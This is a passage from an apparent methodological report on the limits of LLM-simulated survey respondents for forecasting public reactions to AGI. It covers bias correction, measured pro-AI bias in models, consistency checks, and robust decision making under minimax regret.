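Suppose support for a ban rises from 30% to 53% during a simulated town meeting. According to the ICML paper, such a result can come from text the model remembers from training, from obedience to the role in the prompt, or from real interaction among the simulated people. In this example, the model may have been trained on many stories in which a community turns against a machine, it may be giving the answers expected of an anxious payroll clerk, or the speeches may have changed the simulated clerks' answers.

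If the contributions simply add up, the meeting provides one equation with three unknowns:

recall + obedience + interaction = 23 points

The final figure would be 53% whether recall accounted for 20 points and interaction for none, or the reverse. A close match to a real town meeting wouldn't show how much each contributed either.

There is evidence that recall and obedience both affect simulated answers. A model that recognizes a famous experiment can reproduce its known result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that language models could identify the experiment being simulated in 53.1% of cases, and that many published group effects disappeared under stricter designs.

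*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) estimated the average answer for people of each description, then measured how closely individual answers followed it. The correlation was 0.436 for real people, 0.549 for GPT-5-mini and 0.586 for Gemini, so the synthetic respondents followed the average for their description more closely than the people they represented did. The synthetic answers correlated with those people's own answers at only 0.259 for GPT-5-mini and 0.279 for Gemini.

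It is harder to establish whether simulated people interact as real people do. Populations of language models can develop shared conventions that nobody programmed, but *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks whether these reflect social dynamics or patterns learned from the training text.

Researchers can try to separate the possibilities by changing one thing at a time. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes this approach because different rules can produce the same pattern. It measures the effect of an intervention on the suspected mechanism and checks whether the effect persists when the model or wording changes. Jang's sealed monologue, in which simulated citizens couldn't hear one another, was one such intervention. Researchers could try the following for the town meeting.

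| Possible source of the rise | Test | When the result might carry over to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled text | Disguise the topic so that the model doesn't recognize it | If people react as earlier writers expected |
| Obedience to the persona | Reword the persona or remove it | If the descriptions still fit people after AGI |
| Interaction | Stop the simulated people from hearing one another | If they influence one another as real people do |

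These tests are useful for understanding how the simulation works, but they don't show how people would respond. Even if the speeches caused the whole rise in the simulation, they might have had no effect on real clerks.

### Does a forecaster need the mechanism?

Forecasters often manage without explaining what they predict. An insurer can charge young drivers more without knowing why they have more accidents, and a ministry that wants to know how many people will support a ban may not care how the simulation produces its estimate. The ICML paper allows for this by accepting that simulations may generate forecasts and hypotheses.

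A simulation can also get a group's overall behavior right while getting individuals wrong. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated players matched the overall level of human cooperation in a game played on a network, but not people's individual decisions. That would be good enough for someone who wanted to know only the overall level of cooperation among similar players in that game.

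A forecaster's only evidence that a method is accurate is its track record, and that record covers only the conditions in which the method was used. On the ground, a person can forecast rain quite well with a barometer without knowing any physics. In a small airplane, though, the pressure falls as the plane climbs, so the barometer will indicate a storm. A person who knows only the barometer's record will believe that reading, because recognizing that it should be ignored requires knowing how a barometer works.

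A simulation's record on past events supports its forecast of how people would respond to AGI only if whatever made it succeed still holds. If it succeeded by recalling published studies, it will have no studies of the response to AGI to recall. A good record is enough to justify trusting a forecast of the next Senate races, but the case for trusting a forecast of an event without precedent must also explain why the method worked.

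On the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, Jessica Hullman asked in 2025 how anyone expects to simulate "conditional distributions you've never observed". She expects language models to do better at filling in missing survey answers than at extending a survey to new situations.

### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Researchers can correct a simulation's bias without knowing its cause if they have some human answers to the same question. One method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form,

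estimate = synthetic mean + (human mean − synthetic mean for the same people)

Take a question that people can answer today, such as whether they would support a ban on current AI tools in offices. A simulation of 10,000 office workers puts support at 62%. The researchers also poll 400 real office workers chosen at random, and 51% of them support the ban. Then they simulate those same 400 people, and 60% of the synthetic versions support it. The simulation is 9 points too high where they can check it, so the corrected estimate is

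62% + (51% − 60%) = 53%

The poll alone gives 51%. The estimate is 2 points higher because the synthetic versions of these 400 people supported the ban slightly less often than the simulated population did. This suggests that the poll happened to reach slightly too few supporters.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that the correction works in large samples even if the language model is biased. But the 400 people must come from the same population as the 10,000, or the researchers must be able to reweight them to match it, and the model must not have been trained on their answers.

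The correction doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. If synthetic answers say little about which real people support the ban, the extra 2 points are mostly noise. Researchers therefore multiply them by a weight λ (lambda):

estimate = human mean + λ × (synthetic mean − synthetic mean for the same people)

With λ = 1 this is the same formula as before, and with λ = 0 it is just the poll. If researchers choose the best weight, the combined data are as informative as a poll of

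n / (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

people, where n is the number of real people, N the number of synthetic ones, and ρ (rho) the correlation between people's answers and those of their synthetic versions. If ρ is 0.28, about the figure for Gemini above, adding 10,000 synthetic workers makes the 400 real ones worth about 430. The best weight is then about 0.27, and the estimate is 51.5%. If ρ were 0.8, the 400 would be worth about 1,040.

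Actual gains have been closer to the first case. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another study, which used 100 human responses from large surveys, the gain was at most 14%. They also ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias reliably might be just as happy using that data alone.

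A simulation can match the public's average answers perfectly without reducing the number of people researchers need to interview. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling the synthetic answers among respondents would leave every average unchanged but destroy any information about individuals. They found a milder version of this problem when they reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with digital twins. The twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Conversely, a simulation that is 30 points too high for everyone but ranks people correctly becomes useful once researchers use human answers to correct the error.

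### When the correction has no data

Now have the simulated workers vote on a ban a year after the AI service appears, and suppose that 62% vote for it. To correct this figure, the researchers would need the votes of real workers who had lived with the service for a year:

62% + (? − synthetic mean for the same people)

One option is to reuse today's 9-point correction, which gives 53% again. This assumes the simulation will overstate support after AGI by as much as it does now. Wang and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they estimated a correction on participants in a study of political attitudes and applied it to a different group of Americans. They note that this requires extra assumptions about how similar the groups are and how stable the error is, so they don't present the results for the second group as validated. Office workers before and after a year of AGI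 probably differ more than two survey samples do.

Another option is to ask the 400 people how they would vote, but they would also be imagining the event.

Researchers can also assume a maximum error and report the resulting range. If the simulated share is 62% and is off by at most e percentage points, the real share lies between (62 − e)% and (62 + e)%.

| Assumed limit on the error | Why someone might choose it | Range for the real vote |
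|---|---|---|
| 9 points | Same size as today's error in the example | 53% to 71% |
| 20 points | A guess that AGI roughly doubles the error | 42% to 82% |
| 32 points | As large as the worst error in initial support in the simulated Korean panel | 30% to 94% |
| None | No assumption about the error | 0% to 100% |

A forecast that most workers will vote for the ban is justified only if the simulation overstates support by less than 12 points. Current data doesn't establish that, and a few of the simulations described earlier missed by more on questions people had already answered. The range is still useful because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. Readers should expect a majority if they accept that the overstatement is at most 9 points, but shouldn't be confident of one if they think it could be 20.

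*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sorts synthetic consumer surveys into those to trust, those to correct and those to abandon, based on the human evidence and assumptions available for the specific question. The vote after AGI would fall into the last group, at least until workers have used the service for a while and pollsters can ask them about it.

### Ten thousand respondents

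A headline such as "62% of 10,000 simulated workers would vote for a ban" sounds authoritative because ordinary polls rarely reach that many people. The usual formula for sampling error gives

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

This measures how much the figure would typically change if the researchers drew another 10,000 synthetic workers and asked the same model again. It doesn't measure how far the model is from the public. If the simulation is 9 points too high, its total error is

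√(9² + 0.5²) ≈ 9.01 points

A million simulated respondents would reduce the sampling error to 0.05 points, but the total error would still be 9 points. A random sample of about 31 real workers would do equally well, since its sampling error is also about 9 points. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared survey data with the answers of six language models and found that even small human samples gave better estimates of the population's views than the models did.

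Pollsters learned long before language models that a large sample can still give the wrong answer. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million mail-in ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. But the ballots at least came from separate people, any of whom could give an answer the editors didn't expect. Ten thousand synthetic workers all come from one model, and any bias in that model is likely to affect most of them.

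Bias can also make an analysis of who supports a ban look far too certain. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a language model's labels were right 90% of the time. A regression using these labels still gave a result that was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors differ between groups, such as clerical staff and managers.

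### Stories about AGI

Language models are trained on many texts about AGI, including novels, film scripts, forecasts by people in the industry, warnings, and newspaper columns about what the public will do. None of the writers had lived through the arrival of AGI. When a simulated clerk joins a movement to smash servers, the model may be predicting what clerks would do, or it may be repeating a story that is common in its training data.

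A simulation of how people would adapt to AGI can seem to confirm what people already believe. If commentators expect a populist revolt, a model trained on their articles may simulate one, and the commentators can then cite the simulation as support. Published simulations could have the same effect if they enter the training text of later models. Two models that both predict a revolt might have learned it from the same essays, so their agreement is not necessarily independent evidence.

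Forecasters can easily make a simulation more circular by accident. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write questionnaires and another to write the personas and answer for them. The aim was to cover a wide range of possible views, including reactions to AGI, rather than to find the most likely ones. A forecaster who copied this setup would be relying on language models for both the choice of questions and the answers.

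Fiction in the training text can improve predictions as well as distort them, because real people have seen *The Terminator* too. Their first reactions to AGI will probably draw on the same stories, and a model that had never encountered those stories might predict the reactions worse. But a model learns from stories in proportion to how much text there is, while a clerk who has just lost her job will rely more on that experience. The stories may therefore help more in predicting how people react in the first month than in the fifth year.

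Researchers could test how much simulated answers depend on the label "AI" by describing the same event in two ways. In one version, an AI service does the work. In the other, a foreign contractor does the same work at the same price. Researchers could then measure support for a ban under each version, both in the simulation and among real people. If the word "AI" raised support by 25 percentage points in the simulation but by 5 among real people, the model would be relying too heavily on its training text about AI.

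Training text also becomes outdated. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* raises the problem of "value lock-in", where a model preserves the norms and attitudes of the period its text comes from. Like a persona built from an old interview, a simulated clerk in the fifth year of AGI would still have attitudes from before AGI.

### How AI companies train models to talk about AI

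The language models that play the public in simulations about AI are made by AI companies, which train them to take a particular tone on many subjects, possibly including AI. Few studies compare synthetic and human attitudes to AI, and the two described here have conflicting findings.

Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, put 39 questions about AGI to seven language models at the end of 2023. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models averaged 3.77, and 337 people averaged 2.97. The lowest-scoring model, Google's Bard, averaged 3.32, while the highest-scoring of the three human groups averaged 3.09. This study is the closest match to this report's subject, but the models are old, and the human groups came from two university networks in Serbia and an international community of futurists. The models also answered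 without personas.

Newer models still seem to favor AI when they answer as themselves. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 of them to estimate American salaries. Compared with official records, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. In a further test, changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but in the records these AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their non-AI counterparts.

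Trabelsi and colleagues suggest possible causes, including enthusiastic writing about AI in the training text, instructions that tell the model it is an AI assistant, and training that rewards agreeable answers. Their experiments don't distinguish between them. Bojić and colleagues worry that companies could steer models toward opinions that suit them, but a more positive average doesn't show that any company did so.

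In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) found that simulated workers tended to view AI in the workplace unfavorably. They used a 2024 Eurobarometer survey covering all 27 EU countries and gave four language models detailed profiles of up to 12,583 respondents. The models answered 18 questions about AI and digital technology on scales from 1 to 4, where higher is more favorable.

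| Subject of the questions | Average error of the four models |
|---|---|
| AI and digital technology in general | −0.18 to +0.07 |
| Effects on working life | −0.42 to +0.15 |
| Specific uses at work, such as hiring, monitoring and automated dismissal | −0.69 to −0.26 |

On questions about specific uses of AI at work, all four models overstated people's hostility to AI. These questions are the closest to the office-work case, so a simulation with the same bias would overstate support for a ban. The reason for the bias is unclear. Much of what people write about AI that monitors or fires workers is critical, and companies may train their models to be careful about such uses. The models were also newer than the survey, so they may reflect a later, gloomier debate.

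The bias seems to depend on whether a model answers as itself or as someone else, and on which use of AI the question is about. A modeler can't correct for it by assuming that models are optimistic about AI and making every answer a few points more negative. Neither study asked what people would do after losing their work to AGI, so even the direction of the error on that question is unknown.

Researchers could avoid some of this training by using raw language models, which companies haven't yet turned into assistants. That would reduce the influence of a company's preferences but not of the stories.

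### The modeler's choices

To run a simulation, the modeler has to choose a language model, a format for the personas, the wording of the question, the possible answers and a description of AGI. Four models, five persona formats, six descriptions of AGI and three sets of answers allow 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 360 simulations, even with only one wording of the question. Each choice may be reasonable, so an AI company could truthfully report the simulation with the least support for a ban, while a group campaigning for a ban could report the one with the most.

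*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tested how much such choices matter on two common social-psychology scales, then on a well-known part of the original "silicon samples" study by Argyle and colleagues. Some versions of the simulation reproduced the links between people's answers fairly well. Other plausible versions did much worse, and some couldn't produce a complete set of results. A researcher who tried only one version could have been much more optimistic or pessimistic about the method, depending on which version it was.

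No single set of choices was best for everything, and a version that did well on one feature of the data was generally no more likely to do well on another. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in the European survey, where GPT-4.1 mini matched the spread of general attitudes to AI better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but Claude predicted individuals' answers more accurately. So a modeler can't assume that the version that best matches today's polls will also best predict how people would behave after AGI.

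When real outcomes exist, researchers can choose a version of the simulation using half the data and test it on the other half. Without outcomes, they can choose a version in advance and publish the plan, which at least prevents them from picking the result they like. They can also run all 360 versions and report the spread. If support for a ban ranges from 15% to 80%, readers will know that the result depends more on the modeler's choices than on anything the simulation captures about the public.

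Close agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because different models can make the same mistake, as all six did in the Korean reactor study.

### Checks that need no human data

Some faults in simulated answers can be found without any human answers. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three inexpensive checks and try them on ratings of how harmful various false claims would be to particular groups. They had language models answer as men, women and an average or neutral person.

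The first check is logical consistency. A population's average opinion has to lie between the men's average and the women's. Mistral-Large failed this check on four divisive topics, including abortion and illegal immigration, with every prompt the researchers tried. Other models passed on some topics and failed on the rest. The researchers tried four wordings because a model might respond to "neutral" with an impartial opinion instead of an average one.

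They also found that answers could change when a company made a minor update to its model. Between two versions of GPT-3.5, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about two points, and even ratings of control statements such as "A circle is round" changed. A ministry that ran the same simulation before and after such an update could mistake the effect of the update for a change in public opinion.

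The last check compares differences between groups with what experts already expect. Men and women should agree that a statement about circles is harmless, and previous surveys suggest they should differ over abortion. The GPT-3.5 versions produced differences between men and women on both topics, while GPT-4 produced none on either. None of the seven models met both expectations. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

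For AGI, the first two checks work as they stand. If 56% of simulated clerical staff and 6% of managers back a ban, support from a simulated "average office worker" shouldn't be 70%. The check against expectations is harder to apply because nobody has seen how the groups react. A modeler might expect clerical staff to be more opposed than managers, but that expectation is itself a forecast, and rejecting every simulation that contradicted it would hide any real surprise.

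Neumann and colleagues say that passing all three checks would justify only the next step, a comparison with human answers. If a simulation in which 50% of clerical staff and 20% of managers back a ban passes every check, so would one with all its figures halved, to 25% and 10%. The average would still lie between the two groups, the answers would be as stable as before, and clerical staff would still back a ban more than managers do. With the same mix of workers as before, overall support is 41% in the first simulation and about 20% in the second, and a ministry could not use the three checks to decide which to believe.

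## What an unvalidated simulation can still be used for

A ministry that can't tell whether 41% or 20% of office workers would back a ban on the AI service can still look for a policy that would work tolerably well in either case. To do this, it runs many models of how the public might respond and treats none of them as the forecast.

### Many models and no forecast

Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, defines exploratory modeling as using computational experiments to help people reason about very uncertain systems. The idea grew out of an argument at RAND over combat simulations. When British ships sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, the long voyage left time to simulate the coming war, and skeptics challenged the modelers to predict it. The modelers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The skeptics wondered what insight was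 worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) describes running an unvalidated model as an experiment on the model itself, which shows only what follows from its assumptions. That can still be useful, because people often misjudge what their assumptions imply. But the conclusion has to rest on an argument that people can inspect. Bankes thinks that working an argument out on a computer should make it no more credible than working it out on a blackboard.

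Bankes also warns that when nobody can test a model, people tend to judge it by how detailed it is, though the detail adds only an illusion of realism. A synthetic population with 10,000 life stories could easily create this illusion. The alternative is to build several small models, each for a specific question, and add detail only where early runs show that it affects the answer.

The most useful conclusions hold in every plausible model. Nobody can run them all, so analysts have to look for cases that indicate what would happen in the others. For example, if a retraining program fails even when every simulated worker is eager to retrain, it will probably fail under less favorable assumptions too.

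### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM), also developed at RAND, turns exploratory modeling into a procedure. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest asking which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Analysts start with a plan, run it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they revise the plan and test it again.

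*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used robust decision making (RDM). Its existing plan cost too much in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. These failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least a tenth, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Checking supply and demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and storage, which failed in 25.

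The number of failures depends on which assumptions the analysts varied and by how much, so the 120 failures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing.

In another case, the uncertainty was about human behavior. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. The cost to taxpayers depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND analysts couldn't predict this, so they tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100%. Two government agencies had assumed no compensation and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

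Both accounts come from people who developed or applied the method. The analysts could also draw on established knowledge of water supply and insurance, whereas a ministry preparing for AGI would have to guess at much more.

### Choosing a policy by regret

Suppose a ministry can afford to give laid-off office workers either a year's pay as severance or paid retraining. It has three models of how the workers would respond. In the first, they quickly look for other jobs. In the second, they wait for their old jobs to come back. In the third, they protest, and walkouts spread to firms that haven't laid anyone off. The table shows invented figures for the total cost to the country over three years, in billions of dollars.

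| Policy | Workers move on | Workers wait | Protest spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Retraining | 20 | 50 | 90 |

A policy's regret is the extra cost of having chosen it instead of the best policy for what happened:

regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost under the same model

| Policy | Workers move on | Workers wait | Protest spreads | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
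| Severance | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. Under this rule, the ministry would choose severance, although retraining is cheaper under two of the three models. The rule requires no probabilities and limits how much a mistake can cost. But if workers do move on, the ministry will have spent $20 billion more than it needed to.

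The ministry can also ask how likely protest would have to be to justify severance. Let p be the probability that protest spreads, and suppose the other two models are equally likely. Then

expected cost of severance = 50

expected cost of retraining = 35 + 55 × p

Severance is cheaper on average if p is above about 27%. Nobody knows p, but an official who puts it at 40% and another who puts it at 70% can agree on severance without settling their dispute.

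RDM also encourages planners to look for options outside the table. The ministry could begin with retraining and switch to severance if walkouts reach a set level. If this cost 25, 55 and 60 under the three models, its largest regret would be only 10. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting such triggers in advance, and suggest reviewing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. A ministry concerned with the public's response would also need triggers based on people's behavior.

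Under minimax regret, adding an option that the ministry rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose someone adds a wage subsidy to the original two policies, costing 100, 10 and 100 in the three cases. Its largest regret is 80, so the ministry won't choose it. But when workers wait, the subsidy lowers the best possible cost from 50 to 10. Severance's largest regret rises to 50 while retraining's stays at 40, so the ministry now chooses retraining, even though neither policy has changed. Planners should therefore check whether their choice depends on an option they have already rejected.

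### Other reasons to simulate

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons to build a model other than prediction, such as guiding data collection, raising new questions and training practitioners. Epstein adds that people who object to models also rely on them. For example, an official who expects laid-off clerks to cope is using a model of how clerks respond to losing their jobs, but nobody can check its assumptions because the official hasn't written them down.

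An unvalidated simulation can help planners find reactions they have overlooked, because for that purpose it only needs to produce something possible. Suppose a ministry expects to hand payroll over to an AI service smoothly because nobody has threatened to strike. In one simulation, payroll clerks stay at work but stop correcting the service's mistakes, and thousands of people receive the wrong pay. The ministry should then ask real payroll staff whether this could happen. It would be a misuse to report that 15% of clerks would do this because 15% of the simulated ones did. Nor should the ministry rule out a reaction because it never appeared in the simulation, especially since synthetic respondents tend to leave out extreme views.

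Researchers can also use simulations to generate hypotheses. One might be that workers care less about the size of their own severance payment than about whether managers get more. Researchers would need new data from people to support this, and they should say beforehand what result would count against it. It would be a misuse to cite the simulation as support, or to run simulations until one matched the hypothesis.

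Researchers disagree about whether a simulation can explain something without predicting it. Epstein argues that it can, since plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't be used to predict when they will happen. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) objects that separating explanation from prediction goes against centuries of scientific practice. The objection has force, because plate tectonics does predict other things that geologists have measured, such as how fast continents move apart. If a simulated revolt against AI implies nothing that anyone could observe, it is hard to tell whether the simulation is an explanation or just a plausible story.

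Testing survey questions is a more modest use. Synthetic respondents might reveal that some people would take "a ban on the service" to mean a ban on selling it, and others a ban on using it in their own office. Researchers should then ask a small number of real people to explain in their own words what the question means. Skipping this step because the simulation found no problems would be a misuse. Most of the models that Chidichimo and colleagues tested were less sensitive to wording than people are, so a question that confuses people may cause no trouble in a simulation.

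Officials can also use a simulation to rehearse decisions. RAND runs exercises called "The Day After AGI", in which participants respond to an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on one scenario, which led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning, and for playbooks for using them. Girven, who worked on the exercises, describes them as a way to test assumptions and find blind spots before a crisis.

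A rehearsal needs a coherent scenario and an accurate account of what each participant can do. If officials find they can't pay severance to a million people within a month, they can check this against the real payment system. But if the simulated public calms down after the minister's speech, that isn't evidence that the speech would calm the real public.

### A standard for simulated focus groups

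*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. The rules depend on what the party wants to learn, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and how closely the simulation is tied to real people. A ministry could adopt much the same rules.

A political party that wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by discussing it needs human groups, however low the stakes. Novelli and colleagues argue that simulated participants agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. The party can use simulation to compare options, such as three versions of a message, but the requirements increase with the stakes.

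| Stakes | Minimum requirement for comparing options | A ministry's use |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Personas with no data from real participants | Trying out names for a severance scheme |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Simulated people based on real data, preferably with corrections from a quick human check | Drafting answers to common questions |
| Decisions whose errors could spread widely | A simulation corrected with human input, then live groups or experiments before launch | Running a national advertising campaign |

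Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented campaign. Simulated voters prefer message A, but live groups raise different doubts about A and respond more strongly to message B. The party then uses simulation to find attacks that opponents might make on B, revises B, and tests it on people again. Novelli and colleagues don't test whether parties that follow the rules make better decisions.

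They also worry about "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports it. They recommend having one team commission the simulation and another interpret it, and giving someone the authority to demand a human focus group. They would forbid some uses even if the simulation were accurate, including refining disinformation and discouraging particular groups from voting. Staff who rarely run human focus groups may also lose the skill to interpret them.

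Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, warns in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that AI-generated opinions could shape real ones if leaders learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it to the public.

By these rules, no simulation could justify a severance law for the year after AGI arrives. Novelli and colleagues warn that simulations often become unreliable when norms shift quickly, as after a scandal or a major policy change, and advise returning to live groups. But today's office workers can't yet say how they will feel after a year with the AI service. A ministry that must act sooner will have to justify the law another way, such as by showing that it would be easy to reverse or would do tolerably well under many response models.

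### A range can mislead too

A simulation's numbers can influence decisions even if nobody treats them as a forecast. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. If a meaningless number can shift estimates this way, ministry officials who have seen simulated support for a ban range from 30% to 60% may find it hard to take seriously the possibility that real support will be 5% or 90%.

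The range may also be too narrow if the same language model plays the workers in every run. If the simulated public is overly agreeable in a hundred runs, planners can end up more confident than they would after one, because they seem to have considered everything. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally against basing plans on comfortable futures.

Defenders of exploratory modeling can reply that planners should add response models from other sources, such as a threshold model that doesn't use a language model, the history of a factory closure, or a union organizer's account of how walkouts start. Planners can also write down their own range before they see a simulated one, which should make the simulated range less likely to anchor them.

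Planners should then look for assumptions under which their favored policy would fail. For severance, they might assume that firms lay off workers sooner because the government pays for it. If severance costs 140 and retraining costs 60 under this fourth model, the largest regret for severance rises from 20 to 80, while that for retraining stays at 40, so the ministry would now choose retraining. Adding more simulated workers would not have revealed this problem, because it comes from how employers behave.

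The reply deals with the narrow range better than with anchoring, since planners may still fix on whichever models they see first. They also can never know that their list is complete. Because minimax regret weights extreme cases heavily, an opponent could defeat almost any policy by adding an absurd model. Someone still has to judge which models are plausible and give reasons that others can challenge.

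### How evidence could accumulate

Researchers can begin to test response models before AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones in AI, and researchers could run similar tournaments on public reactions. They would publish or seal the exact wording of each forecast and its scoring rule before the event. This also prevents the leaks that spoil many tests on past events.

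For yes-or-no questions, a common scoring rule is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a walkout a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Registered forecasts can also help the ministry choose between its policies. Suppose it gives the protest model a 25% chance of being right, slightly below the 27% at which severance becomes cheaper. The protest model gives a 60% chance of a walkout within three months of the first large layoffs, while each of the others gives 10%. If a walkout occurs, the chance that the protest model is right becomes

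(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

and the ministry should prefer severance. If there is no walkout, the chance falls to about 13%.

Comparing forecasts of AI's early effects with what happens can show which models predict those effects well, and whether their errors grow as AI takes over more work. If the average error were 3 percentage points when AI did 20% of office work and 8 points when it did 40%, forecasters would have good reason to expect larger errors later. They still couldn't tell how large the error would be when AI did 95% of office work, because the relation between the error and AI's share of the work might change.

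Panels question the same people repeatedly, so they can show individual changes of opinion that ordinary polls can't. If support for a ban is 40% in two successive years, a panel can show whether everyone kept the same opinion or equal numbers switched in each direction. It can also show whether people changed their minds before or after losing work, which would be a good test for a simulation meant to model how opinions change. Researchers could also use the panel's answers to correct simulated ones, at least for the conditions its members had lived through.

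The panel has to start before AGI, because people's later memories of what they used to think would be a poor substitute. It can only show how its members respond to stages of AI that have already arrived. It can also lose the members whose answers matter most. If 400 of 1,000 members lose their jobs, and 70% of them back a ban compared with 40% of the rest, overall support is 52%. If half of those who lost their jobs then stop answering, measured support falls to 47.5%. Repeated questions about AI may also make members think about it more than other people do.

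Field studies of places or occupations where AI arrives early would come closest to observing the real response. One precedent is Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel's study of Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families were left without work when the textile mill closed around 1930. The researchers found widespread resignation instead of revolt, which planners who had prepared only for unrest would have missed. People even borrowed fewer library books, although they had far more time to read.

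To estimate AI's effect, researchers could compare an early town with a similar one that still had its office jobs. If support for a ban rose from 35% to 50% in the early town and from 35% to 41% in the other, the estimated effect would be

(50 − 35) − (41 − 35) = 9 points

This assumes that opinion in the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The assumption could fail if, for example, firms introduced AI first where they expected the least resistance.

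A study of a town that loses its office jobs to AI early can show how people respond while most of the country still has such jobs, but not how they would respond if office jobs disappeared everywhere. Workers in the town may be less angry than they would be after AGI, because they can look for office jobs elsewhere. They may also be angrier, because people in other towns still have jobs and they might resent that more than a loss everyone shares.
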